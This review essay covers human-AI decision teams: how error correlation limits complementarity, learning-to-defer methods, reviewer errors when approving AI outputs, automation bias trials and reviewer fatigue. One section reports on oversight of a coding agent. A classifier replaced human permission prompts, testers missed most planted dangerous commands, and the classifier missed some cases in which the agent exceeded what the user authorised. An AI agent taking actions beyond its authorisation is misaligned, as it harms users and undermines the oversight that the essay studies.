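A team is more accurate than the AI alone if it corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than it spoils of the AI's right ones. It is more accurate than the reviewer alone if it does the same with the reviewer's answers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) build their theory on this kind of comparison in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They study teams in which a final decision-maker sees both answers, and apply the theory to seven clinical cases. Teams could outperform both members even when people showed automation bias, if the human's and the AI's errors were unrelated enough. A much stronger AI could prevent this, because people stopped correcting it.

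Steyvers and colleagues work out how much correlation a team can tolerate. They too combine both answers instead of choosing who decides, and they set a higher bar than beating each member alone: a person and a machine must together outperform two people, and also two machines. In their model, each member has a noisy score for every possible label. Let $d$ be the strength of a member's signal, meaning how far the right label's score stands out relative to the noise, and $\rho$ the correlation between two members' scores. The accuracy of a pair then rises with

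$$r_{HH}=d_H\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho_{HH}}},\qquad r_{HM}=\sqrt{\frac{d_H^2+d_M^2-2\rho_{HM}\,d_H d_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2}}$$

where $HH$ is a pair of people and $HM$ a person with a machine (whose noise is taken to be equal). In the experiment the correlation was about 0.7 between two people, about as high between two networks, and only about 0.4 between a person and a network. For the calculation of where mixed pairs should win, Steyvers and colleagues used 0.62 for two people and 0.33 for a mixed pair. With these values and equal signals, $r$ is $1.11\,d$ for two people and $1.23\,d$ for the mixed pair. A network remains the better partner until its signal falls below about 79% of the person's.

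So a less accurate machine can add more than a second person, because it makes different mistakes. This holds only over a narrow range of machine accuracies, which shrinks as $\rho_{HM}$ rises. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same model to language models, again learning the correlation from data.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that above a certain error correlation, no rule that uses only the two members' answers and confidences can beat the better member. On pairs drawn from the same distorted photographs, the average gain was 4.2% when the correlation was below their threshold and an insignificant 0.3% when it was above. It is plausible that teams gain less as error correlation rises, but the threshold is doubtful. Their short formula sets it roughly equal to the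 members' accuracy, which they say is exact only near 50% accuracy. They also say that near-perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, but the formula implies the opposite. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, two equally accurate members always gain something from combination unless their scores are perfectly correlated.

Suppose the AI and the reviewer are both *calibrated*, meaning that of the purchases to which either gives an 80% chance of fraud, 80% are fraudulent. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule that uses only their two probabilities will in some situations be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it in effect always follows the same one. This includes the rule of deferring to whoever is more confident in each case. Such rules can fail because calibration holds on average over all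 the purchases that the AI rates at 80%. Among the ones that the reviewer rates at 30%, the true share of frauds could be almost anything.

The theorem's one safe exception is to overrule the usual decision-maker when the other is completely certain. Any other guarantee requires either independent errors, which nobody can promise when a person and an AI look at the same case, or knowledge of how the two behave jointly. In practice, getting that knowledge requires records of both answers and the correct answer for the same cases.

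*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, the person can use its predictions in a way that guarantees an improvement, even when unsure how good the AI's information is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a perfectly rational person, who is never worse off with an AI's advice but gains less from it when they are more expert or when it overlaps more with what they already know.

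### Turning an error model into a deferral rule

The most direct method trains an ordinary classifier and, separately, a model that predicts from the features of a case whether the reviewer will err. The system then applies the optimal deferral rule to the two estimates. Mozannar and colleagues attribute this approach to Raghu and colleagues (2019) and object that the classifier can't adapt to the human.

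The objection matters most for simple classifiers. Suppose a classifier can only separate two classes with a straight line, and the reviewer makes no errors in one region of the data. A line can separate the classes exactly outside that region, but no line can separate them across all the data. A classifier trained alone tries to fit all the data, so it makes mistakes on cases that it won't defer to the reviewer. If it were trained jointly with the deferral rule, it could ignore the reviewer's region, and the team would make no errors.

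Finding such a pair is much harder than training one straight-line classifier. Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one that does noticeably better than guessing, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof uses a reviewer who always answers "no". The team answers "yes" only if the deferral rule leaves the case to the classifier and the classifier answers "yes". Finding a good pair would therefore solve a problem already known to be hard, that of finding two straight boundaries whose overlap contains exactly the "yes" cases.

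They offer two ways around this. The first is to write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with a commercial solver. This finds the pair with the fewest training errors and can cap the share of deferred cases, but it works only for moderately sized problems. The second is a new smooth training loss that can recover a perfect pair when one exists and also suits larger models.

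Joint training, by design, makes the classifier worst on the cases it expects to defer. Alves and colleagues point out that if reviewers are unavailable, the AI has to decide those cases itself.

A charge for the reviewer's time causes another problem, identified in 2022 by Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. With a fixed charge $c_0$ for each deferral, the loss of Mozannar and Sontag also rewards the classifier slightly for every *wrong* label. On a case that the reviewer gets wrong, the ideal score for label $y$ is

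$$\frac{P(y\mid x)+c_0}{1+L\,c_0}$$

where $L$ is the number of labels. With 100 labels and a charge of 0.1, a label that is certainly right scores 0.10 and each wrong label 0.009, instead of 1 and 0. The right label still wins, so the loss remains correct in theory, but a model trained on limited data can easily confuse scores that close. In a test with 100 classes of images, the classifier's accuracy fell as the charge rose, even on its own training data.

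Their solution is to correct the rule after training. They train with no charge, which gives an estimate $\pi_y(x)$ of each label's probability and an estimate $\epsilon(x)$ of the reviewer's error. The charge enters only in the final comparison, where the system defers if

$$1-\max_y \pi_y(x)\;\geq\;\epsilon(x)+c_0$$

A manager can then raise the penalty for deferring cases on a busy day without retraining anything. The loss from using estimates instead of true probabilities is at most proportional to the average errors in $\pi$ and the reviewer error probability $\epsilon$. A second version freezes the classifier and retrains only the deferral rule. The "expert" in the image test was a larger neural network, so the test doesn't show how accurately anyone could estimate $\epsilon(x)$ for a person.

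### DeCCaF: unequal costs and limited staff

Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework) for fraud departments whose analysts have different weaknesses and can each review only so many cases, and where a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm. It needs less data than many rival methods because it requires only one analyst's decision on each past case, instead of every analyst's.

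The method sets the cost of a missed fraud at 1 and that of a false alarm at $\lambda$, which is 0.057 in the main setting, so one missed fraud is as bad as 17.5 false alarms. During training, it gives each fraudulent case a weight of 1 and each legitimate one a weight of $\lambda$. These weights can change which analyst looks best. Suppose a case has a 10% chance of being fraud. The analyst from the confusion matrix above would be right with probability 88%. A more suspicious colleague, who misses only 10% of frauds but raises false alarms on 40% of legitimate cases, would be right with probability 63%. After weighting, the figures are 77% and 80%, so the suspicious colleague is the better choice.

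With these weights, DeCCaF trains a classifier and a separate model of the analysts' errors. The error model uses the features of a case and an analyst's identity to estimate the chance that the analyst would decide the case correctly. A single model covers the whole team, so one analyst's decisions can improve the estimates for colleagues with short records.

The last step assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, at once. If $\hat P_{i,a}$ is the estimated chance that decision-maker $a$ gets case $i$ right, and $A_{i,a}$ is 1 if $a$ receives the case and 0 otherwise, the system solves

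$$\max_A\sum_i\sum_a \hat P_{i,a}\,A_{i,a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a A_{i,a}=1,\qquad \sum_i A_{i,j}=H_j$$

The constraints give each case to exactly one decision-maker and each analyst $j$ exactly $H_j$ cases. Assigning the cases together matters when analysts' time is limited. Suppose Ana and Ben can take one case each. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and a 90% chance on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Assigning the cases in order gives case 1 to Ana and leaves case 2 to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping them gives 1.80. DeCCaF uses a constraint solver, which returned its best answer within about a minute.

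As printed, the objective gives every case equal weight. To minimise total cost exactly, it would have to multiply each case's term by the amount at stake, $p+\lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of fraud. That amount is about five times as large for a case with a 50% chance of fraud as for one with a 5% chance.

Alves and colleagues tested the method on a public set of a million synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones. Fraudulent applications made up 1.1% of the set. A separate model raised alerts and was set to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. The classifier and nine analysts, simulated with the feature-dependent formula above, then shared the alerts about equally. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts. *One-vs-all*, an earlier method by Verma and colleagues, here trained a separate error model for each analyst and passed a case to the next-best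 analyst when the best had no time left.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm ($\lambda$) | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
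| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row, between 6% and 15% below one-vs-all. Each row averages 25 runs with different training data and workloads. In the top row the advantage is within the noise, as DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of runs. When false alarms had the lowest cost, the error models ranked the analysts' right and wrong decisions no better than chance, so the system had little basis for choosing between people. It could still gain by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier, and with more alerts it beat random assignment in 88% of runs.

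The method probably performs better on simulated analysts than it would on real ones, because the simulated analysts' errors are a smooth function of features that the error model also receives. A real analyst may be swayed by something that isn't in any record, such as a phone call.

Assigning cases well can also lower an individual analyst's measured accuracy. If the system sends the hardest alerts to the best analyst, an annual appraisal might penalise that analyst for the lower score. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for the error model.

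### Several imperfect reviewers

Choosing among reviewers also makes the classifier harder to train. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that joint training with several experts inevitably leaves the classifier underfitted (poor at its own task), because training must also work out which expert to trust. With one expert, this happens only under certain conditions. The paper's method, PiCCE, uses the data to pick one reliable expert for each training case, which makes the problem close to the single-expert one. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) deals with a related difficulty, in which a few experts are best for most cases and the system seldom learns when to use the specialists.

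Teams also change, and most trained deferral rules need substantial retraining when an analyst leaves. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* avoids this with *conformal prediction*, which replaces the classifier's single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains several labels, the system picks the analyst who is best at telling those labels apart. For example, an analyst who confuses cats with dogs may still be the right person to tell cats from lorries.

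In live use, the system generally learns only about the errors of the experts it asks, so a bad early estimate of another expert's skill can persist untested. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies this problem for tasks where the answer is a number. The usual rule adopts the chosen expert's answer unchanged, and its loss is the answer's squared error plus a fee. The paper's method instead learns to correct the answer after asking for it, so the system can consult a biased expert without accepting the bias.

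When reviewers are poor overall, a deferral rule that models them should use them less. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests this on classifiers that first predict properties a person can recognise, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derive the label from them. The system can defer any of these predictions to a person. When reviewers could get the properties wrong, deferring those predictions did not help, and the system adjusted how often it deferred according to both the reviewers' competence and the penalty for deferring.

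## Errors in checking what the AI proposes

The reviewers discussed so far judge cases without seeing the AI's answer. In an approval system, the reviewer sees the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it, as when a coding assistant asks permission to run a command. The reviewer can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. When the AI is good, rejecting right answers can do more damage, because there are far more right answers to reject than wrong ones to accept, though debates about human oversight mostly concern accepting wrong answers.

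### How checking can add errors

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every answer, catching 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejecting 3% of the right ones. The reviewer misses 200 of the AI's 500 errors and rejects 285 of its 9,500 right answers. The team therefore makes 485 errors (4.85%), 15 fewer than the AI would make alone.

In general, let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $d$ the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

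$$\text{team error}=e(1-d)+(1-e)f$$

If the AI improves until it is wrong on only 1% of cases and the reviewer works as before, the reviewer misses only 40 errors but rejects 297 of the 9,900 correct answers. The team's error rate is then 3.37%, more than three times the AI's.

Checking reduces errors only if the reviewer removes more of them than they add, which means $ed>(1-e)f$, or

$$e>\frac{f}{d+f}$$

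Checking does more good than harm only if more than half of the answers the reviewer rejects are wrong, which for this reviewer requires an AI error rate above 4.8%. When the AI's error rate is 1%, the reviewer rejects 357 answers, and only 60 of those are wrong.

The formula counts every caught error as a right answer and every wrongly rejected answer as a wrong one. This is true when there are only two possible answers, since rejecting "genuine" means choosing "fraudulent". With more possible answers, a doctor who spots a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, so $d$ should count only the errors that the reviewer also fixes. If a reviewer rejects a coding assistant's harmless command, the assistant will usually try something else, so the mistake wastes a minute or two rather than producing a wrong answer.

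The formula also gives both errors the same weight. If accepting a wrong answer is $k$ times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even point becomes $f/(kd+f)$. With the ratio of 17.5 that Alves and colleagues used for fraud, the break-even point drops from 4.8% to about 0.3%, and checking is worthwhile again even for quite a good AI. Finally, the formula keeps $d$ and $f$ fixed while $e$ changes, but reviewers who almost never see an error may stop looking for one, and tired reviewers miss more.

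### Poor discrimination or a habit of saying yes

A reviewer may catch few errors because they can't tell good answers from bad ones, or because they accept nearly everything even though they can tell. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how well people detect faint signals such as radar blips, distinguishes between these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

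In the model, each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks, which is a number on a scale. Right answers produce impressions that scatter in a bell curve around one value, and wrong answers produce an equally wide curve around a higher value. The reviewer rejects anything more suspicious than some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity* $d'$ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the *criterion* $c$. A positive criterion means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. (Despite the notation, $d'$ is not the catch rate $d$, and this $c$ has nothing to do with coverage.) Both follow from the two rates in the approval formula:

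$$d'=Z(d)-Z(f),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Z(d)+Z(f)\big]$$

Here $Z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The table compares the reviewer from the example with two invented colleagues.

| Reviewer | Errors caught ($d$) | Right answers rejected ($f$) | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$) | Team error if the AI errs on 5% | Team error if the AI errs on 1% |
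|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 | 4.85% | 3.37% |
| Same eye, accepts more readily | 17% | 0.1% | 2.13 | 2.02 | 4.25% | 0.93% |
| Poor eye | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 | 7.00% | 3.80% |

The second and third reviewers catch the same share of errors, so they would score equally on a test that measured only catch rates, but they need different remedies. Better evidence or training might help the third. The second can already tell correct proposals from incorrect ones and only has a very high threshold for rejecting them.

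Surprisingly, the second reviewer's team makes fewer errors than the first's in both columns. When errors are rare, most suspicious-looking answers are still right, so a reviewer who wants the fewest errors should reject only the most suspicious ones. The criterion that minimises total cost is

$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-e}{k\,e}$$

With equal costs ($k=1$) and the first reviewer's sensitivity, the best criterion is 1.38 when the AI errs on 5% of cases and 2.15 when it errs on 1%. The first reviewer's criterion of 0.81 is too low for both. In this model, checking adds errors only when the criterion is in the wrong place, because a reviewer could always match the AI by accepting everything.

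A very low rejection rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, because how often a reviewer should reject depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer is 17.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one, and 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, the best criterion is about 0.04. A reviewer using it would catch 85% of errors but also reject 13% of the right answers, which few workplaces would tolerate for long.

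Showing people a recommendation seems to move their criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone. Others saw a yes-or-no recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra material, and another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. People in all three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Their criterion fell by 0.19 to 0.34, but neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

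Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it is less clear that it was harmful. The baseline criterion in their study was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes to a theme, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Each person also made only 20 judgements, which is few for estimating either quantity. The experiment does establish that two interfaces can produce the same accuracy with a different mix of errors, and the mix matters for a bank or a hospital.

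### Automation bias, anchoring and stubbornness

Automation bias appears in the approval formula as a low $d$. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish this bias from *anchoring*, in which people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before making their own.

*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many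 would be wrong, so the study measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and its numbers don't carry over directly to a working clinic.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors trained to use AI are still misled by its errors. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% on average with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a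 difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

This trial probably overstates automation bias in the strict sense because both groups had AI advice. The difference between them arose both because flawed advice misled some physicians and because correct advice helped the other group. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

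People sometimes accept an answer because rejecting it is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested labels. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. In the model, effort raises the criterion without changing what the reviewer can see.

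Other studies of professionals have found much less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on computer-assisted pathology, puts its frequency "in its purest form" at about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which readers assessed lung tissue with and without an AI's predictions. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, and AI assistance raised accuracy overall. However, the AI was wrong so rarely that even a reviewer who caught none of its errors would rarely have been misled.

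People can also make the opposite error and ignore good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people's answers differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates correspond to a low sensitivity of about 0.4, meaning that the quality of the advice had little effect on whether people switched.

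Their model shows where the two rates in the approval formula come from. Assume that there are two possible answers, and that the reviewer would be right alone with probability $p_H$, whether or not the AI is right. The reviewer never abandons an answer that the AI shares. In a disagreement, they switch to the AI's answer with probability $s_R$ if the AI is right and $s_W$ if it is wrong. In the notation used here, this gives

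$$d=p_H(1-s_W),\qquad f=(1-p_H)(1-s_R)$$

A reviewer catches an AI error when their own answer is right and they keep it, and spoils a right answer when their own is wrong and they keep it. For a reviewer who is right on 75% of cases alone and switches at the rates that Berger and colleagues measured, $d$ is 60%, as in the earlier example, but $f$ is 16.5%. Checking then helps only if the AI is wrong on more than about 22% of cases, and the AIs in the ten datasets were wrong on 23%. Real reviewers would do somewhat worse, because this calculation assumes that their errors are independent of the AI's and so ignores accuracy drag.

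Whether people rely too much or too little on the AI probably depends on whether they answer before seeing its suggestion. In several of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which gives them a position to defend. In the mammogram study, participants saw the suggestion from the start. Approval systems normally show it from the start too, so a reviewer error model that takes its switching rates from experiments where people answer first will tend to overstate $d$.

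### Approving a coding agent's commands

The largest body of data on approval at work comes from Anthropic, which sells the programming assistant Claude Code and benefits if the assistant can work for hours without interruption. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that an automated classifier would take over most of these approvals, and presented evidence that the classifier is safer than people.

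Users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they check, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read some proposals closely. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

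More informative evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

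Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that the testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier caught (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). This is accuracy drag again, though the second rate is uncertain because it is based on only six catches. Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

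We can't tell from the catch rate of 13.6% why the testers missed so much, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands. If they did so 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, their sensitivity was about 0.8 and they couldn't easily tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they did so 0.1% of the time, their sensitivity was about 2.0 and they mostly had a habit of clicking "approve". The second explanation seems more likely for commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous, and it fits the decline over a session. The testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they approved could hurt them. A developer with access to a live customer database might well catch more.

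Anthropic's data from real use provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and users in the two modes may have been doing different work.

Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If the classifier is treated as the reviewer in the approval formula, those rates give a break-even point of about 0.5%. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually examines every action, and it still recommends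 human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

A permission prompt contains the evidence of danger in its text, but more often a reviewer has to look for it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke a written requirement but passed the tests. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

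Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. The rate was 17% among the six self-described beginners and 57% among the seven advanced programmers. How often participants delegated work to AI agents in daily life made no difference to the rate.

Dissanayake and colleagues then traced where the attempts failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 23, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. Participants examined something relevant to the requirements in 40 tasks, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not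 have exposed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks in which the defect survived, and were hardly more confident when they had fixed it. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Signal detection theory has a weakness here because it treats sensitivity as a fixed property of the reviewer and the material, whereas these reviewers partly chose their own sensitivity by deciding how much evidence to gather.

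Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Fix rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% describes these particular defects more than programmers in general. Developers at work have similar habits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

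Spotting an error and changing the outcome are separate steps, and Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured each in a study of EduPanel, an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own, on ten qualities. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale, and 26 of these errors remained after screening.

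The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. By the approval formula, reviewers with these rates would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong on more than 19% of scores.

Yet the experts seldom revised their ratings. They changed 21% of ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Not revising was fairly safe in this design, because the experts had already made their own ratings and a planted error did damage only if they moved towards it. It would be dangerous in an approval system, where doing nothing usually lets the AI's answer stand. A reviewer error model for approval should therefore count an error as caught only if the reviewer acts on it.

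The AI also helped. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Some of that improvement may come from rating the same video twice, as no group re-rated without the AI. The reference scores also favoured the AI, because a researcher who had seen its comments set them. But the improvement remained, at 0.05 to 0.10 points, when Dong and colleagues used the experts' own blind ratings as the reference.

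### Helping reviewers, and hiding the answer

Some interface designs make people better at checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice, supplied by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

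The gain is real, but the planted errors may have been easy for the traffic light to detect. The researchers wrote them into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no reason for the three other models to make the same errors. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, other language models may well make the same one, and the light could then be green even though the advice is wrong.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily make checking more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied a web-browsing agent that lists its steps for the user to review. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with a redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In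 an earlier round of the study, people found the fewest errors with the display that focused most on the agent's process. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

A more radical remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment with wildlife photographs, telling participants that the AI had deferred an image improved their accuracy, as long as the AI's guess stayed hidden. This makes sense because the AI's guesses on deferred images carry little information but can still anchor the reviewer's judgement.

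Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that hides the AI's answer from people in every case. A person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer. They simulated this with recorded judgements and compared it with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It was also more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons in which the AI explained its advice. It was less accurate in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task where people were barely better than chance.

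The extra accuracy takes extra labour, because the tie-breaker has to decide 22% to 49% of cases. The procedure is also worse at catching the AI's errors, which is the purpose of approval. When the AI was wrong, separate judgements were 11.9 points less accurate than advice, since tie-breakers often made the same mistake as the AI and rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time. When the AI was right, separate judgements were 10.4 points more accurate, because tie-breakers confirmed correct answers that advised people would have rejected. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. Where review is meant to stop a rare but serious error, such as a command that wipes a database, average accuracy is the wrong measure to optimise, and showing the reviewer the AI's proposal may be better despite the anchoring.

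## Reviewer errors that change over a working session

Static error models leave out how reviewers change over a day as they tire, get into practice or become slower to raise an alarm. A deferral system with a good model of these changes could send people cases when they are at their best. The gain would depend on the size of the changes. The best measurements of them come from radiology, where software often records the time of every decision.

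### What the measurements show

*Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) analysed how 197 radiologists read test sets of mammograms. Those who read between 8 and 10 in the morning correctly cleared 82.74% of the normal cases, compared with 71.70% for those who read between 10 and noon. Time of day made no significant difference to how well the radiologists located cancers.

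A change of that size matters for deferral, because an AI that wrongly flags 22% of normal mammograms would make more errors on them than the radiologists at nine o'clock and fewer at eleven. The best deferral rule would therefore change within a single morning. But this is not a simple fatigue curve, because the share of normal cases cleared had recovered to about 81% between 2 and 4 in the afternoon and fell again to about 74% after 4. There were as many assessments as radiologists, so the early and late readers were probably different people. The readings also took place in a workshop, where a third of the cases were malignant and no patient was waiting for the result.

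Error rates also rise during shifts in working hospitals. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a study of 10,090 body scans read by 32 fellows (doctors in specialist training). The share of scans with an error that affected the patient's later care was 1.1% in the first half of the day shift and 2.6% in the second half. At night it was 2.5% in the first half and 3.7% in the second. Some of this rise may occur because patients scanned at night are often sicker than those scanned during the day.

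In other records the drift is very small. Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, examined 35,004 readings and found that the average suspicion score rose by 0.005 points per hour on a five-point scale, or 0.05 points over a ten-hour day.

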